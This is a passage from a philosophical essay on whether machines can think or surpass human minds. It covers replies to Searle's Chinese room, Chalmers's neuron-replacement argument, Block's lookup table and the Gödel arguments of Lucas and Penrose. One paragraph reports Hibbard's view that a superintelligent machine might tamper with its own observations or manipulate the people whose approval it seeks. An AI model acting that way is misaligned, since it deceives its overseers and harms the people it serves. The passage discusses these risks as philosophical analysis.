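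Searle considered the suggestion that the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replied that the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". But that describes what the *man* knows about the Chinese symbols, and the dispute is over whether the subsystem knows more.

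Searle also complained that his opponents had no argument for saying that the system must understand. He had a point, because their only evidence is that the system gives the right answers, and that is weak evidence if a system can give the right answers without understanding. But Searle claimed a simple and decisive refutation, and the thought experiment does not provide one if it leaves open whether the system understands.

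### The robot reply

According to a second reply, the room lacks understanding because it has no contact with the things its symbols stand for. If the computer were inside a robot with a camera and arms, so that it could see hamburgers and pick them up, its symbols would come to mean something.

Searle first points out that this reply gives up strong AI as he defined it, because anyone who makes it agrees that a program needs more than symbols. It also needs the right causal connections with the world. He then puts the man inside the robot. Some of the symbols that reach the man now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and is still shuffling symbols he doesn't understand.

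The first answer succeeds. The second is less convincing, because people don't know what connects their thoughts to the world either. A child who has never heard of the optic nerve can think about a dog. If causal contact with hamburgers makes a symbol mean "hamburger", that contact exists whether or not the man in the robot knows about it. Searle again assumes that if the robot understood anything, the man would know.

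Searle makes a concession when he considers the replies together. If a robot behaved just like a person and had a computer in its skull that simulated a whole human brain, he says, it would be rational and "indeed irresistible" to believe that it had a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He would withdraw that belief on learning that a formal program accounted for all the robot's behaviour, even though the behaviour itself would not have changed.

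### The brain simulator reply

A third group proposed a program that simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a native Chinese speaker while she reads a story and answers questions. They asked why she would understand Chinese if the simulation doesn't.

Searle replaces the neurons with water pipes, whose connections correspond to the synapses in the woman's brain. The man in the room looks up which valves to open and close, and the right answers come out at the far end. Neither the man nor the plumbing understands Chinese. Searle says the program simulates the wrong things about the brain. He argues that, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet, copying the pattern of neuron firings doesn't reproduce the brain's causal power to produce thoughts.

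The comparison with a rainstorm works for some things but not others. A simulated storm isn't wet, but a simulated pocket calculator really does add numbers. It is hard to say whether understanding is more like the storm or the sum, though Searle's opponents think it is more like the sum. Designing a machine is easier to classify, because a circuit diagram drawn by a simulated engineer is a real diagram that a factory can build from.

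This reply is the most relevant to Chalmers's emulation argument because it describes an emulation. Searle denies that the pipes would understand their answers, but he never says that those answers would be worse than the woman's.

### The luminous room

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland agreed with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese. They objected that he had no right to premise 3. In *Could a Machine Think?* (1990) they pointed out that it is almost the same claim as his conclusion, and that the researchers he was criticising were betting on its being false. To show that a thought experiment can't establish such a premise, they invented a parallel argument against the theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves:

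1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves are neither the same thing as luminance nor sufficient for it.
4. So electricity and magnetism are neither the same thing as light nor sufficient for it.

In support of premise 3, a critic in the 1860s might have described a man in a dark room waving a magnet up and down. According to James Clerk Maxwell's theory, this should produce electromagnetic waves and therefore light, yet the room is pitch-black. In fact the magnet does produce waves of the same kind as light, but the man moves it about 10¹⁵ times too slowly for anyone to see them. The critic would have been relying on ignorance of what light is, and the Churchlands thought Searle was relying on ignorance of what meaning is.

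Searle replied that the two cases differ because electromagnetic waves have physical effects, whereas symbols, considered purely as symbols, have none except to bring about the next step of the program. Symbols also have no fixed meaning. The man in the Chinese room could treat his symbols as chess moves, and someone looking through the window might read them as stock market predictions.

This is a good answer if a program is something abstract, like a recipe that nobody is cooking. But a running program is a physical process with many effects, and the researchers had hoped that this process would think. Searle anticipated this objection and replied that his opponents were supposed to consider the physical details irrelevant. Different materials would indeed do, but they had to affect one another in the right pattern. The chess interpretation would also soon become hard to maintain if the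 symbols controlled a robot that was cooking hamburgers.

None of this shows that premise 3 is false. The Churchlands expected little from conventional programs, which they thought had the wrong architecture, and had more hope for systems that resemble the brain. Searle had called the premise a logical truth, but the Churchlands' reply leaves it as a plausible claim that may be wrong.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

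The replies so far mostly defend the possibility that a program understands. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) gives a positive argument, though about conscious experience rather than understanding Chinese. Chalmers imagines a surgeon who replaces the neurons in someone's brain with silicon chips, one at a time. Each chip responds to its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did, so the person's behaviour never changes. The result is a robot with the same functional organisation as the original brain.

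Suppose a surgeon replaces a person's neurons one by one until he is a robot, and the robot has no experiences. Then the person's experiences either vanish when the surgeon replaces a single neuron or fade gradually. A sudden disappearance seems arbitrary. If they fade, at some stage the person is watching a basketball game and says that the colours are dazzling, while experiencing only a dull tinge. He isn't confused or ill, and he reasons as well as ever, but he is completely wrong about his own experience. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes that the experience doesn't fade. On his view, any system with the same functional organisation as the person has the same experiences, whatever it is made of.

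The half-silicon person's reports of dazzling colours give a sceptic no evidence that he sees any, because the chips guarantee that he will keep making those reports either way. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls this the audience problem, because the people the testimony is meant to convince are the ones with a reason to doubt it. Chalmers's argument relies on it being implausible that someone could be so wrong about his own experience, but a committed opponent may accept that he could be.

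The argument is also limited because Chalmers's principle leaves open whether anything other than neurons and similar cells can have the required organisation, as Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. If nothing else can, the surgeon would never find a chip that worked.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, a view he calls "biological naturalism", a name borrowed from Searle. A computer's software is separate from its hardware, so the same program can run on many machines. Seth thinks that what a brain does can't be separated in this way from what it is made of. Neurons take in energy, repair themselves and get rid of waste, and these processes affect when they fire. A silicon chip that did exactly what a neuron does would therefore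 need something like a metabolism. Seth also connects experience with the brain's work of keeping the body alive. He concludes that conscious AI is unlikely on the present path, but less unlikely if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. His essay *The Mythology of Conscious AI* (2026) makes the same case for general readers.

Seth separates consciousness from intelligence, which he treats as a matter of doing the right thing, and objects to the assumption that consciousness will arrive along with intelligence. His view implies that a neuron is more complicated than a switch, but this doesn't rule out brain emulation, which only has to reproduce the brain's behaviour approximately. If a build-up of waste makes a neuron fire, the modellers can add a variable for the amount of waste. The simulation then needs more computation, perhaps much more, but the program itself doesn't need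 a metabolism. AI systems that don't emulate a brain don't need to model these details at all.

### Is anything a computer without an observer?

A decade after the Chinese room, Searle raised a different objection, which he thought he should have seen at the start. The Chinese room was supposed to show that symbols don't have meaning on their own. *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* argued that physical objects don't have symbols on their own either.

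In Searle's view, something is a computer only because somebody treats some of its states as 0s and others as 1s, whereas a heart pumps blood whether or not anybody knows about it. Engineers make computers from transistors, but in principle they could use cogs, water pipes or trained pigeons, so no particular physical feature makes something a computer. People can assign 0s and 1s to the states of anything. Searle wrote that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a popular word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. If so, we discover nothing about the brain by calling it a computer.

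The usual reply is that running a program takes more than going through a matching series of states. In the example of the coin-operated turnstile that illustrated Putnam's idea, anyone can choose three successive states of a wall and label them "locked", "unlocked" and "locked", as if someone had paid and gone through. But a real turnstile would have stayed locked if that person had pushed without paying, and nothing in the wall corresponds to that fact. To run a program, an object must be structured so that it *would* go through the right states for every input the program allows, including inputs that never occur.

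Chalmers added another condition in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). The state of a complicated program has many separate parts, such as the contents of each memory cell. Each part must correspond to a separate part of the object, and the object's parts must affect one another as the program specifies. A laptop running WordStar meets both conditions, but the wall doesn't.

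Searle accepted that a stricter definition along these lines could probably avoid the conclusion that everything is a computer. His deeper objection was that somebody still has to assign the symbols. This is partly true. For example, an electronic gate might put out a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. If "high" stands for 1, the gate computes AND, since the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If "high" stands for 0, the same gate computes OR, since the output is 1 when at least one input is 1. Human convention determines which function the gate computes, but not how it responds to voltages. A computer-controlled machine tool cuts the same piece of metal whatever anyone calls the voltages.

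Observer-relativity is therefore a problem, though perhaps not a fatal one, for people who say that the mind is a computation. It doesn't limit what computers can do. In the same paper Searle says that a computer can obviously simulate the brain, in the sense in which it can simulate the weather or the New York stock market. He assumes too quickly that the brain's workings can be described precisely as a series of steps, which Penrose, for one, denies. But if Searle is right, he has granted the most disputed premise of the emulation argument, apart from its timing.

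### Block's conversation table

Searle leaves the contents of his rule book vague, whereas Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* specifies a program that passes for a person in conversation and is plainly stupid. Block did not claim that all programs are stupid. He wanted to refute the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

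His machine has to pass an hour-long version of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Programmers first list every possible conversation that fits into an hour and keep those in which one side talks sense. To be consistent, they might write that side as Block's Aunt Bertha would have done. The finished machine works like this:

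1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence.
4. It carries on in the same way until the hour is up.

Block says that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to a man who seems to play brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once because he copies each one's moves against the other, so the grandmasters think of all the moves.

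This table was too large to build even when conversations were limited to 5,000 characters. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) calculates its size for an hour-long test. With 95 characters to choose from and a limit of 500 per message, there are about 7 × 10⁹⁸⁸ possible messages. Nearly all are gibberish, so McDermott allowed only messages built from 10,000 common words, with a little room for names and punctuation. That still leaves about 3 × 10³⁶⁷. The observable universe contains about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, a unit of volume far smaller than an atom. If each unit could hold one reply, the replies to the judge's first message alone would fill more than 10¹⁸² universes. Each further exchange multiplies the total, so over 50 exchanges the table grows to roughly 10¹⁸,³⁵⁰ entries. (McDermott prints 10¹⁷,⁵⁰⁰, which seems to be a slip,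 but the table would be impossible to build at either size.) The table should also contain timings, because a program posing as Aunt Bertha would give itself away if it divided 40,803 by 203 instantly.

Block knew that the table was too big for the world as we know it, but he suggested that it might fit in a region where matter is infinitely divisible. This is reasonable for his purpose, because a definition of intelligence is wrong if it misclassifies any possible machine, even one that nobody could build.

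The size of Block's machine does matter when people use it to argue that real machines aren't intelligent. A program that fits in a data centre can't store an answer to everything, so if it answers a wide range of unexpected questions well, it must be working out at least some of its answers. Block agreed that his comparison with a toaster doesn't apply to such programs. He wrote that if engineers gave a machine general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence isn't its parents'.

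McDermott went further and doubted that the table itself lacks intelligence. Suppose a program accurately modelled a human mind, and an automatic procedure converted it into an equivalent table by working out all its replies in advance. No programmer would have thought of the table's puns. The table would be the same program in a faster but much larger form, and McDermott saw no reason to say that the conversion had removed its intelligence. Intuitions on either side about a table of 10¹⁸,³⁵⁰ entries are probably unreliable.

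### Searle on superintelligence

In 2014 Searle applied his views to superintelligence in *What Your Computer Can't Know*, a review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom, a philosopher, had argued that machines far more intelligent than people could be extremely dangerous. Searle told readers not to fear "super intelligent computers intentionally setting out on their own to destroy us", as The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes him. He wrote that such machines would literally have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He accepted that a computer doesn't need consciousness to fly an aeroplane or win at chess, but he argued that a malicious machine is a danger only if its malice is real, which requires consciousness.

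The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, replied that Searle was wrong about this, because the danger lies in what a machine does. Self-driving cars can kill people whether or not they have motives, which is why Google worked so hard to make its cars safe. A system that ran the whole world economy could do far more harm. Many of the dangers Hibbard lists involve no malice. A machine might learn to tamper with its own observations, or to manipulate the people whose approval it was built to seek. People might also become careless as they use superintelligent machines to compete with one another.

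Hibbard has the stronger argument. By Searle's own account, a chess program doesn't want to win, yet it still beats its opponents. Bostrom's best-known example, a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, needs a goal only in the sense that the chess program has one. Searle's argument would show that such a machine wasn't wicked, but the machine could still be dangerous.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle attacked in the same review, agreed with him that computers can't think or know anything. But in a letter to The New York Review of Books, he wrote that they outperform people at more and more tasks "despite being no cleverer than a toaster". He considered the pressing issue to be what these machines make possible. His position is consistent, and it shows that someone can accept everything Searle says about understanding and still worry about what computers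 can do.

### Could a machine design a better one without understanding anything?

Suppose engineers outside the Chinese room send in a full description of the room's own program, in Chinese, and ask for a better one. The man inside looks up the symbols, follows the rules and, many lifetimes later, sends out a long document.

In Searle's story, the man's answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. Some native speakers of Chinese are excellent computer scientists, and the programmers could have modelled the rules on one of them. If they did, the document contains the kind of design she would have produced. The engineers can build and test it. If it works, they have a better program, although the man doesn't know he has designed anything. They can then put the new rules in the room and ask again. Good's argument does not fail here, because it requires each design to be good but does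 not require anyone to know what the design means.

The document might be nonsense. Searle assumed that a program could answer like a native speaker, but his assumption isn't evidence that anyone can write one, let alone one that improves on its programmers' best work. If the design fails, though, the fault is in the rules, and better rules might correct it. Someone who thinks no rules could ever be good enough is rejecting Searle's thought experiment, which supposes perfect outputs without understanding. They need a different argument about what programs can't do.

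The common remark that AI "doesn't really understand, so it will never invent anything" sounds like Searle's argument, but it usually uses "understand" in a different sense. A teacher says that a student understands calculus if she can solve problems unlike the ones in the textbook. A machine that lacked this kind of understanding would be a poor designer, and its makers could find that out by giving it unfamiliar problems. The Chinese room has this kind of understanding by stipulation. If Searle is right, it lacks the kind that makes no difference to the answers.

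## Does Gödel's theorem show that minds surpass machines?

The best-known argument that people can do something no program can do comes from mathematical logic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of exact rules for proving statements about addition and multiplication leaves some true statements unprovable. Lucas and Penrose argued that people can see that these statements are true, so a human mathematician cannot be a computer. If they are right, no program can give all the right answers that people can, whereas Searle was willing to suppose that one could.

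Most philosophers and logicians find the argument unconvincing, but Cheng (2019) notes in *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* that they disagree about what is wrong with it.

### What Gödel proved

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of proof exact enough for a machine to list every theorem. The standard system for arithmetic is Peano arithmetic, or PA. It uses 0 for zero and S for "the next number after", so S0 means one and SS0 means two. Two of its axioms are *x* + 0 = *x* and *x* + S*y* = S(*x* + *y*). These are enough to prove that one plus one is two. The second axiom gives S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0). The first gives S0 + 0 = S0, so the sum is SS0.

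A machine can check such a proof by comparing the shapes of the symbols. It can also list every theorem of PA by checking every string of symbols, shortest first, and printing the last line of each one that is a correct proof. Every formal system therefore corresponds to a Turing machine that prints its theorems.

A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if it proves only truths. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can still prove falsehoods. An inconsistent system is useless because, in ordinary logic, a contradiction implies every statement.

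Gödel gave a number to every statement and proof, much as a computer stores text as numbers. Whether one number encodes a proof of the statement encoded by another is then a question of arithmetic that anyone can settle by calculation. He used this code to construct a sentence of arithmetic, G, that is true exactly when PA has no proof of G.

Suppose PA proved G. Some number would encode the proof, and PA could verify that by calculation. PA would then also prove that G has a proof, which amounts to disproving G, so PA would be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G is true. This result, the first incompleteness theorem, holds for every formal system that contains a modest amount of arithmetic, including the very strong systems that mathematicians use for set theory.

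The second theorem is that a consistent system like PA cannot prove its own consistency. The claim that PA is consistent, written Con(PA), is itself a claim about numbers, namely that no number encodes a proof in PA of 0 = 1. The reasoning in the last paragraph is elementary enough for PA to reproduce, so PA proves "if Con(PA), then G". If PA could also prove Con(PA), it would prove G, which a consistent PA cannot do.

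Adding Con(PA) to PA as an axiom makes G provable, but the resulting system, PA₁, has a Gödel sentence of its own. PA₁ allows more proofs than PA does, so "encodes a proof in PA₁" is a different property of numbers, and Gödel's construction gives a different sentence, G₁. If PA₁ is consistent, it can prove neither G₁ nor Con(PA₁). Adding Con(PA₁) as an axiom produces PA₂, which has its own Gödel sentence, G₂, and so on. Because the new axioms follow a pattern, a programmer can add the whole infinite series at once, but the result is still a formal system with its own Gödel sentence.

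Cheng warns that adding a system's consistency statement to it isn't always safe. For example, PA can be extended with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. PA cannot refute this axiom, because that would mean proving its own consistency, so the new system is consistent. But the new system proves that PA is inconsistent, and therefore that it is inconsistent itself, since it contains PA. Adding the true statement that the new system is consistent then produces a contradiction. The series that starts with PA avoids this problem because PA's axioms are true of the natural numbers, which is a stronger condition than consistency.

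### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a cautious conclusion about minds in a 1951 lecture. He compared the truths of arithmetic with the statements that an idealised human mathematician, who has unlimited time and memory and never makes a mistake, could prove by any method. Logicians call these statements "absolutely provable", and *K* stands for the collection of them.

Suppose a machine could list exactly the statements in *K*. They are all true, so the corresponding formal system is sound, and by the first theorem it misses some truth. The idealised mathematician cannot prove that truth, because it isn't on the list, and cannot disprove it, because it is true. Hence Gödel's disjunction:

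> Either no machine can list exactly the statements that an idealised human mathematician could prove, or there are mathematical questions that no human could ever settle.

Both halves of the disjunction could be true. Gödel believed that no machine matches the mind and that no mathematical question is beyond human reason, but he did not claim to have proved either. He did claim that the disjunction as a whole was a "mathematically established fact", as Koellner (2018) explains in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*. Gödel thought that mathematicians, unlike machines, can find new axioms and develop new theories. The logician Emil Post also took incompleteness to show that mathematics must remain creative.

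Gödel believed that the human mind surpasses any machine, but he also considered what would follow if he were wrong. In pure mathematics, the mind would be equivalent to a machine that cannot fully understand its own workings. Everything the mind proved would be true, but nobody could prove that the program describing it produces only truths. People might mistake this ignorance of themselves for unlimited ability.

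### Lucas's argument

Lucas claimed to have refuted the possibility that Gödel left open. His paper *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) argues roughly as follows:

1. Someone claims that Lucas's mind is a certain machine.
2. The statements of arithmetic that this machine can produce are the theorems of some formal system.
3. If the system is consistent, it cannot prove its Gödel sentence, so the machine cannot produce that sentence as a truth.
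4. Lucas can see that the sentence is true.
5. So Lucas's mind is not that machine.

A mechanist can add the missing sentence to the machine, but that makes it a different machine with a different Gödel sentence, and Lucas can repeat the argument. *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes a later passage in which he claims only that the mind is better than each proposed machine in one respect "and therefore different".

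The gap is in step 4. Gödel's theorem shows only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, and the system can prove this conditional too, just as PA proves "if Con(PA), then G". Lucas surpasses the machine only if he knows that the system is consistent. Hilary Putnam made this objection to him in conversation before Lucas's paper appeared, and published it in *Minds and Machines* (1960).

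Knowing that a system is consistent can be very hard. Koellner gives the example of PA with the Riemann hypothesis added as an axiom. The hypothesis is an unsolved problem about prime numbers, with a million-dollar prize for solving it. It is equivalent to the claim that no whole number has a certain property, which a computer could check for any given number. If the hypothesis is false, some number has the property, PA can verify this by calculation, and the enlarged system contradicts itself. Conversely, if the enlarged system is inconsistent, PA disproves the hypothesis, which must then be false because PA proves only truths. The enlarged system is therefore consistent exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true.

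Lucas might reply that an idealised mathematician could settle the matter in principle. But he would have to say this about every formal system, and no Turing machine can decide the consistency of every formal system. If Lucas assumes that the mind can, he assumes from the start that the mind surpasses every machine.

He also replied that an inconsistent machine would assert anything at all, whereas people drop a contradiction when they notice one, so human inconsistencies are mistakes and not settled policy. He pointed out that mathematicians can sometimes prove a system consistent from outside it, as Gerhard Gentzen did for arithmetic. He suggested, too, that people have to assume their own consistency to think at all.

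The first reply is reasonable as a description of people, but a program can also drop contradictions when it finds them. As Lucas admitted, a proof from outside a system relies on further assumptions that somebody could question, and nobody can step outside their own mind to check it. An assumption that people can't avoid making may still be false.

In *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967), the philosopher Paul Benacerraf objected that any formal system that matches a human mind is probably extremely complicated. Lucas understands PA well enough to trust it, but he might not understand his own program if someone printed it out. He can conclude only that either no formal system captures human arithmetic or people cannot comprehend the one that does.

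Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help him find the Gödel sentence. They could, because a mechanical procedure can write down the Gödel sentence of any given system. But they could not easily give him a reason to think that ten million lines of code never lead to a contradiction. His answer also weakens his case, because a computer that can write the Gödel sentences of other machines can challenge those machines just as he does.

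C. H. Whiteley's 1962 reply to Lucas uses the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. Everyone else can see that it is true and say so, but that doesn't make them cleverer than Lucas, because the sentence was constructed specifically for him.

### Knowing that one is a machine without knowing which

These objections leave open whether someone could repair Lucas's argument. To find out, Koellner uses a formal theory called EAT, which adds axioms about truth and absolute provability to PA. The axioms give Lucas's side a very powerful idealised mind:

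1. It can prove every truth of elementary logic.
2. If it can prove "if A, then B" and can prove A, it can prove B.
3. Whatever it can prove is true.
4. If it can prove A, it can prove that it can prove A.

The mind Koellner assumes can prove even those truths of logic that contain more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. He makes this generous assumption deliberately, because if even such a mind might be a machine, assuming a less powerful one won't help Lucas.

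The logician William Reinhardt showed that EAT proves Gödel's disjunction, so in this setting Gödel was right to call it an established fact. The disjunction alone does not establish the half that Lucas wanted. Reinhardt distinguished three versions of the claim that the mind is a machine. In the table, *F*ₑ is the list of statements that machine number *e* prints, and "*K*" before a statement means that the idealised mind can prove it.

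| Claim | In symbols | In EAT |
|---|---|---|
| Some machine matches the idealised mind | ∃*e* (*K* = *F*ₑ) | Consistent (Reinhardt) |
| The mind can prove that some machine matches it | *K*∃*e* (*K* = *F*ₑ) | Consistent (Timothy Carlson) |
| The mind can prove of a particular machine that it is the match | ∃*e* *K*(*K* = *F*ₑ) | Refutable (Reinhardt) |

EAT therefore cannot prove that the mind surpasses every machine, because its axioms are consistent with the opposite claim. They are even consistent with the idealised mathematician proving that it is a machine, as long as it cannot prove which one.

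The last two rows are easy to confuse. A detective may know that somebody in the house is the murderer without knowing who. Koellner suspects that this kind of confusion misled people who thought they had a proof. Gödel's theorem refutes the claim that we could identify our own program and prove that it matches us, but it does not show that we have no program.

A defender of Lucas can still look for a principle that EAT leaves out, but now has to say what that principle is. Koellner says only that EAT seems to cover everything Lucas's side assumes, because that side never listed all its assumptions.

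### Penrose's new argument

Penrose's first book on the subject, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), defends an argument close to Lucas's. *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) contains a cleverer one, in which a mathematician supposes that she is a particular machine and derives a contradiction. This version doesn't require anyone to inspect the machine and find it consistent.

In *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, Stern reconstructs Penrose's argument line by line. Let F be any formal system, and let "I am F" mean that F proves exactly the statements that I can absolutely prove. Let F′ be F with "I am F" as an extra axiom, and let G(F′) be the Gödel sentence of F′.

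1. If I am F, then F is sound, because whatever I can prove is true.
2. If I am F, then F′ is sound as well, because its one extra axiom is true.
3. So if I am F, then G(F′) is true.
4. But if I am F, then F′ is consistent and cannot prove G(F′). This means that F cannot prove "if I am F, then G(F′)", since anything F′ can prove with the help of its extra axiom, F can prove in the form "if I am F, then …".
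5. I have just proved "if I am F, then G(F′)", in line 3. So it is something I can prove.
6. If I am F, then F can prove it too, which contradicts line 4. So I am not F.

The argument applies to any formal system F, so it seems to follow that Penrose is not a formal system. This closes the gap in Lucas's argument, because Penrose doesn't have to know that F is consistent. That follows from supposing that he is F and from his confidence in his own soundness.

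The argument uses two principles about absolute provability. Line 1 uses the principle that whatever is absolutely provable is true. Line 5 uses necessitation, a rule that lets anyone who has proved a statement conclude that it is absolutely provable. Work by the logicians John Myhill (1960) and Richard Montague (1963) shows that these principles, though they sound harmless, together lead to a contradiction. The proof takes only a few lines and uses Gödel's method to construct a sentence, D, that is true exactly when D is *not* absolutely provable.

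1. If D were absolutely provable, it would be true, and so it would not be absolutely provable. Therefore D is not absolutely provable.
2. That is exactly the condition for D to be true, so D is true. This is a proof of D.
3. By necessitation, D is absolutely provable, which contradicts step 1.

This proof does not assume that anyone is a machine, so the two principles contradict each other whether or not the mind is one. Penrose therefore cannot blame the contradiction in his line 6 on the supposition "I am F". From inconsistent premises he could just as easily have proved that he *is* F. EAT avoids the contradiction because its grammar allows one to put "it is absolutely provable that" in front of a sentence, but not to construct D.

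Chalmers was one of the first to point out the inconsistency. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (Chalmers, 1995), a review of Penrose's book, he grants that human reasoning may well be sound but doubts that we can *know* it is. A defender of AI can then say that human powers match some sound formal system that cannot prove its own soundness. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, also concludes that the premises are inconsistent if Penrose applies "true" and "provable" without restriction. He adds that the usual restrictions either spoil the reasoning or need further assumptions.

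Stern tries several repairs. One is to apply the two principles only to ordinary statements of arithmetic, which excludes D. But "I am F" is not an ordinary statement of arithmetic either, so lines 2 and 5 no longer work. Another is to express the principles with a separate notion of truth, as Koellner does. Once Stern fills the gaps in that version, its assumptions are inconsistent too.

Stern found a different argument that reaches Penrose's conclusion without contradiction, using a respectable theory of truth. It relies on how that theory treats the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true". In ordinary logic, it is provable that either the liar sentence or its negation holds, but this either/or statement does not count as true in the theory. A mind that proves only truths therefore never proves it, while any formal system with ordinary logic does. The mind differs from every such system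 only by failing to prove a law of logic, which is not the advantage Penrose had in mind. Stern rejects the argument because it depends on an oddity of the theory.

Gödel had hoped that a solution to paradoxes like these would lead to a proof that the mind is not a machine. Koellner (2018) tests this hope in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*. Building on a theory by the logician Solomon Feferman, he constructs a consistent system, DTK, in which "true" and "provable" can apply to sentences that contain those same words. DTK proves Gödel's disjunction, but Penrose's new argument is invalid in it. DTK can neither prove nor refute the claim that the mind surpasses every machine, or the claim that some questions are beyond all human proof. Both claims remain undecided when Koellner strengthens the principles about provability, and he gives reasons to think that no plausible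 change to the theory of truth would settle them.

Koellner suspects that the two halves of the disjunction are either too vague to be true or false, or are about as good as any examples we will find of questions that no human can settle. In both cases, Penrose has no proof that the idealised mind surpasses machines. Nobody has used these methods to show that it is a machine, either.

### Penrose's replies, and machines that make mistakes

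Penrose has continued to defend the new argument, including at a conference for Gödel's centenary in 2006. Three of his replies address the main objections.

He answers Benacerraf's suggestion that our program may be too complicated to understand by saying that mathematicians don't obey obscure rules on trust. They break a proof into steps until each step is simple and obvious. This describes proofs well, but a program that *finds* proofs may be too complicated to understand even if each proof is easy to check, just as a chess player's brain is much harder to understand than the rules of chess.

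Penrose answers the objection that we cannot know that we are sound by insisting that we can. But if this knowledge includes the two principles he uses, he has to give up or restrict one of them, and Stern could not find a restriction that saves the argument.

Penrose responds to the fact that mathematicians make mistakes by distinguishing these mistakes, which mathematicians can correct by their own standards, from what they hold to be "unassailably" true. Only the unassailable part has to be sound. Drew McDermott complained that the term was far too vague. He gave the example of Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map, which competent mathematicians accepted for eleven years until Percy Heawood found the mistake.

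Penrose can say that Kempe's proof was never unassailable, but mathematicians in 1885 did not know that. A mistake by Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, is a worse problem for Penrose because it concerns consistency itself. Frege built a system on axioms he thought were truths of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction. If Frege could not see that his own short list of axioms was inconsistent, it is hard to believe that people have a general ability to see whether axioms are consistent.

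In a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, long before Lucas wrote, Turing said that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent. He added that the theorems that more or less prove this put no limit on the intelligence of a machine that isn't expected to be infallible. In 1950 he noted that although every machine has its limits, nobody had proved that the human intellect has none.

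No program can decide infallibly, for every formal system, whether the system is consistent, but a simple program can always end up with the right answer if it is allowed to make a mistake first. It starts by answering "consistent", then works through the system's proofs one at a time. If it finds a contradiction, it changes its answer to "inconsistent" and stops. Its last answer is always right, and it changes its answer at most once. But while the answer is "consistent", nobody can tell whether it is the last. Putnam studied such "trial and error" procedures in 1965.

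Lucas's argument doesn't work against this program. The program gives some false answers and later retracts them, so its answers taken together are not the theorems of a sound system. The answers it never retracts are all true, but no machine can list exactly those. Gödel's theorem is about a machine that never retracts its conclusions. Mathematicians sometimes change their minds, and Lucas relied on that when he defended them against the charge of inconsistency.

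The program is useless as a mathematician because it labels every system consistent until it finds a contradiction. A better one would weigh evidence, such as how long people have used a system without finding a contradiction and whether its axioms are true of something familiar. Most mathematicians have no better reason than this to trust the standard axioms of set theory.

### What would follow for real machines

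If all these objections fail and Lucas was right, then no program can produce exactly the mathematics that an idealised human mind could produce. Koellner stresses that this claim is narrow. It concerns only mathematical statements, and he explicitly excludes creativity. The idealised mind also never tires, never makes a mistake and can prove a theorem too long to write down in the observable universe, so no living mathematician matches it either.

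In 1983 the philosopher David Boyer objected to Lucas's argument on the ground that human output is finite, the same fact that makes Block's table possible in principle. Lucas replied that what matters is what a living person *could* still do. The reply is fair if the question is whether the mind is a machine. But whether a machine can match or surpass human engineers depends on what they actually do in a working life, and Gödel's theorem sets no limit on how well a program can do that.

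The advantage Lucas claimed for minds would also make little difference to an intelligence explosion. By his own account, the mind is better than each machine in one respect. A machine might be unable to recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence and still design better processors and learning algorithms than any person can. The argument would rule out Good's chain of machines designing better machines only if that design work required the insight that programs lack, and neither Lucas nor Penrose showed that it does.

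The second incompleteness theorem would be an obstacle for one kind of machine, a designer that builds a successor only after proving, in its own formal system, that everything the successor can prove is true. If the designer's system is consistent, it cannot prove this even about an exact copy of itself. It could approve only successors that reason in a weaker system. To do better, it would have to accept less than complete proof, such as tests of the new machine and proofs that particular parts of it are correct, which is the best evidence human engineers have ever had.

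Lucas's conclusion also would not rule out machines that are not computers, which Chalmers's version of the intelligence-explosion argument allows. Penrose infers that the brain must rely on physics that no computer can simulate. If the Gödel argument fails, he loses his main reason for thinking so, but the claim could still be true.

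## Could the brain rely on physics that no computer can simulate?

Even without the argument from Gödel's theorem, Penrose could be right that the brain uses a physical process that no computer can simulate, however much time and memory it has. If he is, a brain emulation would leave out something that matters to thinking.

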